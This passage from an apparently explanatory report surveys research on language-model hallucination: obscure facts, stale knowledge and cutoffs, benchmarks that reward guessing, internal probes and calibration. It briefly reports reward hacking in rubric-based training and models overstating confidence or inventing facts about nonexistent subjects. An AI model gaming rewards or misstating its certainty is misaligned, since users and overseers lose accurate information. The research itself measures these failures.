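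The correlation also leaves out most of the mistakes. Claude Opus 4.6 gave the expected code for 45% of phrases and a nonexistent one for 14%. For the other 41%, it gave real codes that did not match the answer key, which Born and colleagues did not count as hallucinations. Some of these may be defensible, since the key came partly from software made by their employer, which sells a competing product. But a doctor who receives a real code for the wrong condition has still been given false information. The near-zero correlation does not show whether such errors are more common for rare conditions.

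In *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of fame more directly. They paired scientists who had similar careers and wrote a description that fitted both, then added one fact that ruled out one of them. The model had to choose which of the two scientists matched. Across 2,925 questions, error rates ranged from 2.5% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 37% for DeepSeek V3.2 without reasoning.

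Models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, the opposite of what would be expected if they simply favoured famous names. GPT-5.2 at its high reasoning setting was wrong 8.2% of the time in those cases and 13.5% of the time in the others. All eight model configurations also made fewer errors when at least one of the pair was in the top 1% for fame.

Hu and colleagues disproved a bias towards famous names, but their result still fits the evidence that models know less about obscure people. A model that knows a lot about a famous scientist can recognise that the decisive fact rules that person out.

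Missing knowledge still mattered in this test. Separate questions checked whether GPT-5.2 knew the decisive fact for each scientist. It chose the wrong scientist 6% of the time when it had answered both questions correctly, and 37% of the time when it had missed at least one. But because it usually answered both correctly, 53% of its errors were on pairs for which it had shown it knew the facts. Obscurity cannot account for those errors, and adding more facts to the training data might not prevent them.

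*MemoReason* (2026) also reports a weak result, from a reading task. It replaced the names in 100 documents with fictitious ones and measured how much a model's accuracy fell on questions about the documents. The size of the drop had no clear relationship to how often the original names appeared in the training data. But the model was given the documents, so the test measured how much familiar names help with reading and provides little evidence about recall from memory.

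### Saying less about obscure subjects

A model's error rate on obscure subjects can also stay low because it writes less about them. Giordano and Razniewski (*Beyond Questions*, 2026) asked models to list every fact they could about a subject, then compared the lists with Wikipedia and other web pages. Precision is the share of listed facts that these sources supported, and recall is the share of the sources' facts that the model listed. The comparison below groups 600 subjects by their number of Wikidata statements.

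| Model | Measure | Under 20 statements | 20–49 | 50 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Precision | 76% | 75% | 79% |
| GPT-5.4 | Recall | 24% | 29% | 39% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Precision | 51% | 51% | 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Recall | 26% | 28% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Precision | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Llama 4 Scout | Recall | 8% | 6% | 8% |

GPT-5.4 listed a much smaller share of the facts about obscure subjects than about famous ones, but the facts it did list about obscure subjects were nearly as likely to be correct. The small difference in precision could be due to chance.

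The instructions encouraged this behaviour. They suggested 50 to 100 facts for very popular subjects and as few as 5 or 10 for less popular ones, and told the model to return an empty list if it did not know the subject. In the RIDIC test, by contrast, GPT-5 made about 27 claims about each obscure river and 30 about each well-known one, and its precision was about a third lower for the obscure rivers.

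Other results from Giordano and Razniewski also suggest that writing less improves precision. When they raised the suggested number of facts from the lowest setting, GPT-5.4's precision fell from 78% to between 71% and 73%, and DeepSeek V3.2's fell from 69% to between 49% and 55%. At low reasoning effort, Claude Opus 4.6 returned empty lists for 90 of 500 subjects, and its precision was 85%. At high effort, it returned 15 empty lists, and its precision was 77%.

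Telling a model to hold back is not enough for every model. DeepSeek V3.2 had the same instructions as GPT-5.4, but its precision was 12 points lower on obscure subjects than on famous ones. Giordano and Razniewski also tried 100 subjects that do not exist, for which the models should have listed nothing. GPT-5.4 listed facts for 22 of them, DeepSeek V3.2 for 43 and Llama 4 Scout for 91. As in the RIDIC test, the real subjects were not extremely obscure, because each needed a Wikipedia article of at least 2,000 characters and ten Wikidata statements.

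A model writing freely about a subject can choose the facts it is most likely to get right. But if a customer asks for one firm's refund period, the model has to give that fact, abstain or make something up. GPT-5.4's steady precision on facts it chose is therefore a poor guide to how it would answer such a question, especially since its lists left out about three-quarters of the known facts about obscure subjects.

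## How errors arise on recent events and changed facts

Even a famous fact can be missing from a model's memory, such as the winner of an election held after the training cutoff. Events from the last month before the cutoff are also thinly covered in the training data, like niche facts, because people had only a few weeks to write articles and reference entries about them or mention them in passing. This is true however important the events later become. If a fact changed late in the training period, the data contains far more text stating the old version than the new one.

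### When an office changes hands

Tom Wolf was governor of Pennsylvania from January 2015 until January 2023, when Josh Shapiro succeeded him. Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, has a cutoff of September 2022. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked this model who governs Pennsylvania in 2024, and its answer was Wolf.

The model's training period covered more than seven years in which news articles called Wolf the governor and none in which they called Shapiro that, so "Wolf" was a highly probable continuation after a question about the governor of Pennsylvania. This kind of error, in which a model names a former holder, is stale recall.

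A slightly later cutoff might not have helped. If the training text had ended in March 2023, two months after the handover, and journalists had written about the governor at a steady rate, articles about Governor Wolf would still have outnumbered those about Governor Shapiro by about 48 to 1. A model can use dates in the text to work out which name is newer, but it doesn't always do so. When asked who coaches the football club Paris Saint-Germain in 2026, Llama-2 named Thomas Tuchel instead of Luis Enrique. Tuchel had left in December 2020, almost two years before the model's cutoff.

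In the other kind of error, confabulation, the model names someone who never held the post. When asked who coaches the Croatian club NK Lokomotiva in 2026, Llama-2 answered Bilić instead of Jelavić. Bilić does not appear in the club's recorded list of coaches. Lokomotiva gets far less coverage than Paris Saint-Germain, so the model may not have learned the name of any of its coaches.

To count these errors, Elbadry and colleagues wrote 3,511 questions about heads of government, head coaches, chairs of organisations and company owners, and used Wikidata to check who held each position when. They tested six open models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and cutoffs between September 2022 and June 2024. They use "stale recall" only for naming someone who had left the position before the cutoff, like Tuchel, and call answers like Wolf "obsolete-current". If both count as outdated, Llama-2 gave 355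 outdated names and 864 confabulated ones. Confabulations outnumbered outdated names in all six models, making up 52% to 86% of the two combined.

Larger models may invent fewer names and repeat old ones more often. Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B have the same cutoff, but the share of confabulations was 73% in the smaller model and 52% in the larger one. This is only one pair of models, both much smaller than commercial assistants.

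Many of the confabulations probably stem more from obscurity than from recency. Gemma-2-9B, the most accurate of the six models, gave the right name only about a quarter of the time even on questions whose answers had not changed since the cutoff. Some answers may also have been misclassified as confabulations because Wikidata's list was incomplete or the matching program missed a spelling.

### Signs of an outdated answer inside the model

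Many hallucination detectors measure uncertainty, for example how widely a model spreads its probability over possible next words. This can catch a guess, but a model may be very confident in an outdated answer because it learned it from many documents that were correct when they were written. In Elbadry and colleagues' test, 31% of the outdated answers showed less uncertainty than the median correct answer.

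The researchers tried eleven existing methods for detecting uncertainty or error, and none could reliably tell which facts had changed since the cutoff. They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that it would rank a randomly chosen changed fact above an unchanged one. Guessing scores 0.5, and the methods averaged between 0.49 and 0.56.

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. Elbadry and colleagues then trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to predict from these numbers whether the answer to a question had changed since the model's cutoff. The probe scored between 0.80 and 0.93 on positions it had not seen in training. A second probe distinguished stale recall from confabulation with scores of 0.89 to 0.99.

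The first probe might have learned only that a question about 2026 is more likely to concern a changed fact than a question about 2015. To limit this shortcut, the researchers used only questions about years after each model's cutoff, which lowered the scores by 0.09 on average. They also compared the probe with a formula based on how often each position had changed hands before the cutoff. On the same questions, the formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91.

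The most convincing test used pairs of models with different cutoffs. Both models received the same question about a position that had changed hands between the cutoffs, so only one model's information was out of date. The probe gave that model the higher score at least 97.5% of the time. Since the questions were identical, the difference must have come from the models.

The models therefore contain information about which of their facts are likely to be out of date, but further experiments suggest that they do not use it when they answer. A company could use this information to decide which answers to check. In a simulation where 20% of answers were checked, the probe found 63% of the outdated ones, compared with 45% for a measure of uncertainty about the first word. However, a probe needs access to a model's internal numbers, which customers of closed commercial models do not normally have.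 It also worked less well on facts that training text rarely mentions with dates, scoring 0.78 on the rarest quarter and 0.95 on the most common. The study does not show whether the signal exists in models much larger than 9 billion parameters.

### Stated and effective cutoffs

Developers often publish a cutoff date, but a model's effective cutoff, the date after which it stops answering reliably, can be much earlier. In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) measured effective cutoffs with 1,713 questions about news from 2021 to 2025, or about seven a week. They chose questions that nobody could have answered reliably before the event, such as the date of the actor Adan Canto's death. They told each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate. Another model scored each reply from 0 to 2 for agreement with the correct answer, and a statistical program looked for dates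 at which the average score shifted.

The table compares the results with each developer's stated cutoff and the cutoff each model gave when asked. The last column shows how often each model declined to answer after the final drop in its score.

| Model | Stated by developer | Stated by model | Measured drops | Declined afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | Oct 2023 | 99% |
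| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Jan 2025 | Jul 2024 | Mar and Jun 2024 | 99% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Jan 2025 | Apr 2024 | Feb 2023 and Dec 2024 | 95% |
| Grok 4 | Nov 2024 | Oct 2023 | Nov 2024 and Jan 2025 | 77% |
| Kimi K2 | Jul 2025 | Apr 2025 | Feb 2023 and Jan 2025 | 67% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Jul 2024 | Sep 2021 | Sep 2023 | 32% |
| Gemma 3 4B | Aug 2024 | Nov 2023 | Jan 2024 | 13% |

A model can score lower without making more false statements, because an abstention also fails to match the correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4's average fell from 1.25 to 0.93 in February 2023, while the share of questions it declined rose from 29% to 47%. If abstentions scored zero, its average on the questions it answered was about 1.75 before and after the drop. Pęzik and colleagues suggest the drop marks the end of an early phase of training, but the model may instead be more cautious about later events.

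The results for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, are more worrying. Although instructed not to speculate, it answered about two-thirds of the questions after its effective cutoff. On the same assumption, its average score on those answers was only about 0.3 out of 2, so most of them must have been wrong or badly incomplete.

On the online leaderboard that Pęzik and colleagues maintain, several newer models' average scores fall before their stated cutoffs. GPT-5, whose stated cutoff is the end of September 2024, averaged 1.86 on events from May 2024, 0.91 for July and 0.51 for September. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 1.57 for November 2024 to 0.14 for January 2025, its stated final month. Claude Opus 4.5, whose stated cutoff is August 2025, had already fallen from 1.50 for December 2024 to 0.21 for March 2025. Each month has only about 30 questions, so small differences mean little, but these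 falls are far too large to be noise.

As of April 2026, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists both a training data cutoff and a "reliable knowledge cutoff" for each model, and the second date is either the same or earlier. Claude Sonnet 4.6 has a training data cutoff of January 2026 and a reliable knowledge cutoff of August 2025. For Claude Opus 4.7, both dates are January 2026.

Older text in the training data can widen the gap. In 2024, Jeffrey Cheng and colleagues estimated models' effective cutoffs by finding which dated versions of Wikipedia articles each model predicts best. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that OLMo-7B, an open model whose training data run to early 2023, best predicts versions from early 2020. Cheng and colleagues attributed such gaps to outdated pages in web crawls and to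 duplicates that developers had failed to remove.

A model can also make the opposite error and treat something real but recent as fake. *HALLMARK* (2026) tested whether models can tell genuine academic references from invented ones. It compared GPT-5.1, which has a cutoff of September 2024, with GPT-5.4, which has a cutoff of August 2025. The rate of wrongly flagging genuine papers was lower for the newer model, by 28 percentage points for papers from 2024 and earlier and by 42 points for papers from 2025. But GPT-5.4 still flagged 28% of the genuine papers from 2024, which should have been within its training period. The two models probably differ in more than their cutoffs, so the later date may not explain the whole improvement. In a customer reply, a model making the same kind of error might deny that the company's newest product exists.

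OpenAI released GPT-5.4, the most recent model in any of these tests, in March 2026, six months after its training data ended. Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, about ten months after its training data ended. If a company keeps using a model for another year, the gap grows by a year.

### What models report about their own knowledge

A model's answer about its own cutoff is unreliable, as the table shows. A model cannot learn its cutoff from reports published after its training, so it depends on what developers tell it and on text about earlier models. In the table, gpt-oss-120b gave September 2021, which is also the stated cutoff of GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, so it may have been repeating a description of that model.

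In *LLMs Don't Know What They Know*, Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can recognise which individual facts they know, using 2,226 facts about the US economy from 1999 to 2026, including inflation figures, share prices and interest-rate decisions. For US inflation in June 2023, for example, the models chose between 3.0%, 3.4%, 3.2% and 2.8%. A separate version listed each value twice, once with a statement that the model knew the value and once with a statement that it did not know and was guessing.

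Many such figures are easy to guess because they barely change from month to month. Qian and colleagues therefore measured accuracy on 1,340 facts that a model could not get right by repeating the previous month's value. They also adjusted for the US central bank's tendency to leave interest rates unchanged. Guessing would give about 27% accuracy.

| Model | Answered correctly | Said it knew | Correct when it said it did not know |
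|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76% | 38% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 54% | 28% | 48% |
| GPT-4o | 50% | 20% | 34% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43% | 48% | 29% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 37% | 69% | 30% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36% | 71% | 31% |

GPT-5 reported knowing far fewer facts than it answered correctly, while the two small Qwen models reported knowing about 70% but did only slightly better than guessing. The multiple-choice format partly explains GPT-5's result, because a share price is easier to recognise among four options than to recall unaided. GPT-5 could truthfully report that it did not know Intel's closing price for January 2021 and still pick $55.51 from the list.

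How a model handles facts from after its knowledge ends matters most for sending messages, and GPT-5 handled them well. Its accuracy and its claims of knowledge both dropped in the third quarter of 2024, in line with its stated cutoff, and it answered that it did not know practically all of the 231 later facts. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell to the level of guessing after mid-2021, but it kept claiming knowledge until early 2023, seven quarters longer. Every question explicitly offered a "don't know" option, which a customer's email does not, so the results show that GPT-5 can recognise the limit when asked, but not how often it would mention the limit unprompted.

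Llama-3.3-70B also shows that a model can have different effective cutoffs for different subjects. It did well on Pęzik and colleagues' news questions until February 2023, more than a year and a half after its accuracy on economic figures had collapsed. On average, about ten news outlets had covered each story in the test, far more than cover most monthly statistics or changes to a firm's prices. A cutoff measured on major news is therefore probably later than the model's effective cutoff for the facts that businesses write about.

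### What giving the date repairs

Unless someone supplies the date, a language model has to infer the current year from its training. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the inferred year tends to fall near the end of the training data. When they asked OLMo2 models for the current year, the answer depended on post-training. After standard post-training, the models consistently output 2023. The smaller model output 2021 when the researchers removed all post-training examples containing numbers of 1000 or more, and 2223 when they added 200 to every year in the post-training data.

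Developers can correct this by putting the date in the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's message. Van Adrichem and colleagues told a small OLMo2 model trained to use such a date that the current year was one between 1900 and 2250. When asked for the year, the model answered correctly 94.6% of the time. A correct year should help with tasks like working out someone's age or which year "last March" refers to.

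However, the date in the system prompt rarely corrected the model's choice of tense. The researchers gave the model openings such as "In 2025 there" and measured whether it was more likely to continue with a past-tense verb, such as "was", or a present or future one, such as "will". They repeated this with many different years to find where the model switched from past to future. Including the date moved the switch to the right year only 1.7% of the time. A model might therefore state correctly that it is 2026 but still write about a 2025 conference as if it had yet to happen.

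Larger models did better, but not consistently. Qwen3.5-27B always stated the right year and used the matching tense for 53% of the years tested. Gemma 3 27B stated the right year in 30% of cases and used the matching tense in 26%. These tests included years as distant as 1900 and 2250, so they do not measure how often a model makes such mistakes when the real date is only a year or two after its cutoff. They also covered only open models with at most 27 billion parameters.

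Adding a date to a question also cannot supply facts the model never learned. Elbadry and colleagues' question about Pennsylvania specified 2024, but Llama-2 still answered Wolf. Similarly, Qian and colleagues found that telling models to answer as if it were an earlier date changed their wording more than the knowledge they drew on. GPT-5's claims that it already knew the outcome fell from 39% to 1%, but its accuracy barely changed, from 76% to 75%.

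A model given the current date can add a warning, abstain or run a search when its information may be old. This works best when a question obviously concerns the present. Pęzik and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 70B whether factory workers with 15 micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood needed intervention. The model relied on older, less protective American thresholds and did not mention that the European Union had made 15 micrograms its limit in February 2024. The question did not refer to time, so even a model given the date might not have checked for newer limits.

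When a question uses words like "current" or "latest", a model's instructions can specify which year they refer to, as *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) did in its tests of models with web search. The search must then find an up-to-date page, and audits of chatbots' answers about the news show that it often fails to.

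## Why models answer instead of saying they do not know

A model that never learned someone's birthday can avoid an error by saying it does not know. How often it does this depends on what its developers reward and on whether anything inside the model marks the difference between facts it has learned and answers it would have to make up.

### Why a guess beats an abstention

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an abstention. A guess therefore never scores less than "I don't know", and it sometimes scores more. On a multiple-choice question with four options, a blind guess earns a quarter of a point on average. Kalai and colleagues proved that abstaining is never the best choice under this scoring, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer, because at least one possible answer has some chance of being right.

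A penalty for errors changes the calculation. Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* points, an abstention scores zero, and the model has a probability *p* of being right. If it answers, its expected score is:

*p* − *L*(1 − *p*)

The expected score from answering is above zero only when *p* is greater than *L*/(1 + *L*), so the model should answer above that threshold and abstain below it. With *L* = 3 the threshold is 75%, because a model that gets three answers right and one wrong gains three points and loses three. With *L* = 1, as in the net score, the threshold is 50%, and with *L* = 9 it is 90%. An ordinary test has no penalty, so the threshold is zero and any guess that has a chance of being right raises the expected score.

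Giving partial credit for abstaining has the same effect. If a wrong answer scores zero and "I don't know" scores 0.75 points, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% likely to be right. C. K. Chow analysed the tradeoff between errors and refusals in 1970, long before language models, and many exams for people deduct marks for wrong answers.

The right penalty depends on the use. If one wrong refund promise costs a firm as much as it gains from nine correct replies, its assistant should answer only when it is more than 90% likely to be right. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) sets the penalty, *L*, at 4 for products that answer questions from a collection of documents, which gives a threshold of 80%. It tests the products without disclosing the penalty to them, so its scores reflect how readily they abstain by default.

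### What developers' tests reward

In June 2025, Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks selected from four influential leaderboards. The benchmarks included SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. Nine gave essentially no credit for admitting ignorance. The tenth, WildBench, uses a language model to grade replies to real users' requests on a ten-point scale. Its instructions assign 5 or 6 to a fair reply that contains hallucinations and 3 or 4 to one that does not help the user, so a made-up answer could score higher than "I don't know".

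*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) finds the same gap in four other well-known benchmarks, which test general knowledge, common sense, programming and arithmetic. It also cites an audit of MMLU, the general-knowledge test, that found errors in about 6.5% of all questions and 57% of those on virology. A model that rightly declined to answer a faulty question would score zero, the same as one that lacked the knowledge to answer.

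The rewards developers use in training can create similar incentives. In rubric-based training, a grading model checks each reply against a list of criteria. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) classified 12,956 such criteria and found that 90.2% of their total weight rewarded replies for including something and 8.6% for leaving something out. During training, the model met more of the first group (42.5%, up from 27.6%) and slightly fewer of the second, while its replies became longer and contained more incorrect claims. This correlation does not prove that the criteria caused the errors.

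The case against accuracy scores has a similar weakness. The survey shows what the benchmarks reward, but not how much weight developers give them when deciding which model to release. OpenAI released GPT-5-mini even though it is slightly less accurate on SimpleQA than the older o4-mini.

GPT-5-mini also shows that a model can abstain mostly on questions it would get wrong. When the researchers told it that only correct answers would earn credit and that it should guess if unsure, its abstentions fell from 63.2% to 1.5%. Its correct answers rose by 5.8 percentage points and its wrong answers by 55.9. If its other answers stayed much the same, it was right on about 9% of the questions it had previously declined to answer.

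### Four models and a consistency check

In February 2026, Kalai and colleagues put all 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 to test how scoring affects the case for reducing hallucinations. They then added a check in which the model answered each question twice, independently, and judged whether its two answers agreed. It kept the first answer if they agreed and abstained otherwise.

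The table shows the results when the question did not mention scoring. The published scores with *L* = 1 are the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, so the share of wrong answers can be worked out by subtracting the score from the share of right answers.

| Model | Right, no check | Right, with check | Wrong, no check | Wrong, with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
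| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers from three of the models and one-third from Claude Opus 4.5, which abstained on about a third of the questions even without it. It also discarded some right answers, lowering every model's accuracy by 3 to 13 points, so a developer who wanted the highest accuracy would leave it out. But when scoring deducted one point per error, all four models scored higher with the check, and GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.28.

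The researchers used default settings and did not adjust for cost, so the table is not a fair ranking. It is also unclear which model one row describes, because the guide to the experiment's code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, lists GPT-5.2 where the published paper lists GPT-5.

In a further test, the researchers used what they call an open rubric, stating the scoring rule in the question. This made the models more cautious. With *L* = 1 and without the check, Grok 4's score rose from 0.02 to 0.22 and GPT-5's from 0.05 to 0.18. The models abstained more as the stated penalty increased, but at *L* = 3 and *L* = 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so each would have done better by declining every question.

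A negative score at *L* = 3 means fewer than 75% of the answers a model chose to give were right, even though the instructions made answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right was above 75%. At *L* = 9, fewer than 90% were right. The models adjusted to the stakes but still overestimated how likely their answers were to be right.

With open rubrics, the check improved every model's score at every penalty, which supports Kalai and colleagues' proposal to add stated penalties to existing benchmarks. At *L* = 0, however, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of abstaining when they disagreed, and accuracy rose by only one or two points. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that users rarely state how confident they want a model to be. A customer who asks about a refund will not mention a confidence threshold, so the firm has to build one into the assistant's instructions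 or training.

### Whether the model registers a gap

A model can follow a threshold only if it has a usable estimate of its chance of being right. Researchers have looked for such an estimate in the numbers a model computes as it processes a question.

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku declines to answer by default. A circuit, or set of connected patterns of activity, leads the model to reply that it has too little information. When a question names someone familiar, such as the basketball player Michael Jordan, patterns that respond to known names suppress this circuit and the model answers. The circuit stayed active for the unfamiliar name Michael Batkin, and the model declined. When the researchers artificially activated the known-name patterns, the model consistently replied that Batkin plays chess.

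The same failure can happen naturally when the model recognises a name but has learned nothing about the person. A minor official whose name appears in a few committee lists could therefore be a riskier subject than one who never appears. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, even on short prompts.

A model can also recognise a name and still get the fact wrong. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) separates errors that draw on what a model has learned about a subject from errors that do not. A model that wrongly completes "Barack Obama was born in the city of" with "Chicago" is drawing on a real association, because Obama is often mentioned with Chicago. A model that gives Portland as the birthplace of the little-known Brenda Johnston has no such association to draw on.

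To sort the errors, the researchers blocked the model from drawing on the subject's name and measured how much its predictions changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and as unassociated otherwise. Across 12,293 questions, Llama-3-8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

The mix of answers depended heavily on the subject's popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. For the least popular subjects, 94% of answers were unassociated errors, 1% were associated errors and 5% were correct. For the most popular, 34% were unassociated errors, 14% were associated errors and 52% were correct. Associated errors made up about 1% of the mistakes on obscure subjects and 29% of those on popular ones.

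Only the unassociated errors were easy to detect. A probe that read the model's internal numbers at the last word of the question separated them from correct answers with an AUROC of 0.93, where guessing scores 0.5. For associated errors, the same method scored 0.69. Using the probability the model assigned to its answer instead scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones, no better than guessing. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the internal signals mostly reflect whether a model is recalling something, and give little indication of whether what it recalls is true.

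Training a model to refuse ran into the same difficulty. After training on examples of unassociated errors, Llama-3-8B refused 82% of new questions that led to such errors, but only 28% of those that led to associated errors. It also refused 29.5% of questions it had previously answered correctly. Training it on associated errors instead raised the refusal rate for questions that led to them to only 33%.

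The gap between the two kinds of error comes partly from how the researchers defined them. They chose associated errors for their strong reliance on the subject's name, so these errors resemble correct answers in that respect, as expected. But they also resembled correct answers on other measurements, such as how strongly the model's internal numbers represented the subject. The study used only sentence completions and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

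*Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) also finds that known and unknown facts leave different traces, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. It reports that when a model has the relevant knowledge, the signal of truthfulness depends mainly on information flowing from the question to the answer. For less popular facts, the signal comes from patterns in the answer the model has just written. A classifier can use the model's internal numbers to identify which route it is using, which the paper interprets as a form of self-awareness. This is compatible with Cheang and colleagues' measurements, since a model's internal state could reflect whether it is recalling something without reflecting whether the memory is correct.

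Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) claim in *Correctness Is a Direction* to have found a signal of correctness itself. They averaged the difference between a model's internal numbers for right and wrong answers over 50 example questions, then scored new answers by how far they lay in that direction. This detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the model's own probabilities. The direction learned from factual questions did not work on a test of common misconceptions. The paper is also listed under the title *Do Hidden States Know More Than the Model Says? Mostly Not*, which suggests that the researchers have changed their conclusion. Even if the result holds, it is about as good as that of Cheang and colleagues' best probe on associated errors.

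### When the right answer is inside the model

Models sometimes make errors even though the correct answer is detectable inside them. In *On the Tip of the Tongue*, Ruscio and Thompson (2026) gave eight open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters 500 questions each. When a model failed a question, they looked in its middle layers for the first token of the correct answer and compared it with up to eight alternatives of the same type, such as other cities for a question about a birthplace.

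Three methods of reading the model's layers ranked the correct token first in 23% to 43% of failures. A control method trained on random labels did so in 10% to 15%, so chance explains part of this result but not all of it. The methods often disagreed about which failures contained the answer, and all three agreed on only 10% to 16%.

The researchers then strengthened the correct token in the last layer until its support matched the typical level in successful answers. This made it the model's first choice in 83% to 92% of failures, but only 31% to 38% of the completed answers were right. An answer that starts with the right first name can still end with the wrong surname. The repair was no easier when the correct token had been detectable in the middle layers. The method requires someone to supply the correct answer, so it can't fix errors in practice.

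Rewording questions gave clearer evidence that models can fail to use what they have learned. For some facts, a model answered correctly in one question format and wrongly in another. When the researchers copied its internal numbers from the successful version into the failing one, partway through the computation, the correct first token scored highest in 56% to 89% of cases. Copying numbers from a different question had this effect at most 12% of the time. The test used only 18 to 45 pairs of successful and failing versions per model.

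What looks like hidden knowledge can also result from a poorly placed cutoff between answers. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) describes a 0.6-billion-parameter model that answered "yes" to every question in a test where half the correct answers were "no". It still gave "yes" a higher probability when "yes" was correct, so moving the cutoff could recover the distinction without access to the model's internals.

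### What post-training does to confidence

Post-training can weaken the signals that distinguish a guess from a memory. In *The Alignment Paradox*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared five open models with their pretrained-only versions on 22,267 factual questions. They counted an error as highly confident if the model gave its wrong answer an average per-token probability of at least 95%.

| Model | Confident errors before | Confident errors after | Wrong among confident answers, before | Wrong among confident answers, after |
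|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 4% | 25% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 3% | 26% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 38 | 596 | 3% | 11% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 4% | 23% |

After post-training, the models made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors, partly because they were more confident in general, including when they were right. The last two columns account for this by showing the share of highly confident answers that were wrong. That share still rose, from 3% or 4% before post-training, which is about what good calibration would produce, to between 11% and 26% afterwards.

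Some of the increase in confident errors after post-training comes from the question format. The post-trained models received the questions in a chat format, while the pretrained ones continued a list of examples. Three post-trained models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their pretrained versions when both received the same plain format. Huang and colleagues conclude that the training itself accounts for most of the increase, but their counts support this only weakly. Removing the chat format eliminated about half of the increase in Mistral-7B, two-thirds in Qwen3-8B and 85% in Llama-3-8B. The direction of the training effect is well supported, but its size is uncertain, partly because the counts vary between experiments. Qwen3-8B in its chat format made 1,768 confident errors in one and 924 in another.

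Huang and colleagues attribute the training effect to preference optimisation, in which a model learns from pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. The standard method rewards the model for widening the gap in probability between the two, however wide it already is. A model that never learned the relevant fact can still widen the gap by becoming more certain. The researchers capped the gap, with a lower cap where the original model was less sure. After one round of training, Mistral-7B made 2.4% fewer confident errors with the cap than with the standard method. After eight rounds it made 35% fewer, mainly because the standard method had got much worse.

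These results complicate Cheang and colleagues' finding that errors about obscure subjects are easy to detect. That finding appears to come from pretrained models. In the post-trained models that Huang and colleagues tested, confident errors were most common for fairly obscure subjects. A measure of how much a model's answers vary in meaning distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.78 before post-training and 0.51 afterwards. A company running a finished assistant may therefore find its probabilities less useful for detecting errors than studies of pretrained models suggest.

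The confident errors also tended to recur. When Huang and colleagues asked the same question ten more times with some randomness, 68.4% of these errors came back as the same false name. Checking for agreement among ten answers removed 6.8% of these errors and kept about 97% of the correct answers.

This seems to contradict the SimpleQA test, where asking twice removed up to two-thirds of all errors. But that test also counted uncertain errors, which are the most likely to change between attempts, and asking twice discarded between 8% and 27% of the right answers. The test also used much larger models. Asking twice catches many unstable guesses, but it misses false answers that the model repeats.

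Huang and colleagues also disagree with Ruscio and Thompson about whether a model that answers wrongly still contains the correct answer. In more than 35% of the confident errors they examined, the correct token ranked below fiftieth among the model's options, and they found no trace of it with probes. Ruscio and Thompson studied failures at every level of confidence and required only that the correct token beat a handful of alternatives. Both could be right if models often have the correct answer available when they make uncertain errors but usually lack it when they make confident ones.

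### Confidence in words

A customer cannot see the model's probabilities or internal layers, so the reply's wording is their only sign of doubt. Evidence on how well wording matches accuracy is more limited than evidence on internal signals, and much of it concerns older models.

Edge's *SimpleQA* summarises a 2024 test in which OpenAI researchers asked four of the company's models to state their confidence as a percentage. Answers given with higher confidence were more often right, and the larger models' stated confidence was closer to their accuracy than the smaller models' was. All four overstated their confidence, so answers given with 75% confidence were right less than 75% of the time. Answers that a model repeated more often over 100 attempts were also more likely to be right. For o1-preview, the best calibrated of the four, the frequency of an answer roughly matched its accuracy.

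On harder questions, models' stated confidence can far exceed their accuracy. Kalai and colleagues note that in June 2025 most models on the leaderboard for Humanity's Last Exam had calibration errors above 70%, and none answered more than 30% of the questions correctly. A model that claimed 90% confidence on every question but got only 15% right would have a calibration error of 75%. The exam's questions were chosen to defeat leading models, so the gap should be smaller on everyday requests.

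Models can also understate what they know, as GPT-5 did in the multiple-choice test on economic facts. Whether they overstate or understate it depends on the model, the subject and how someone asks the question.

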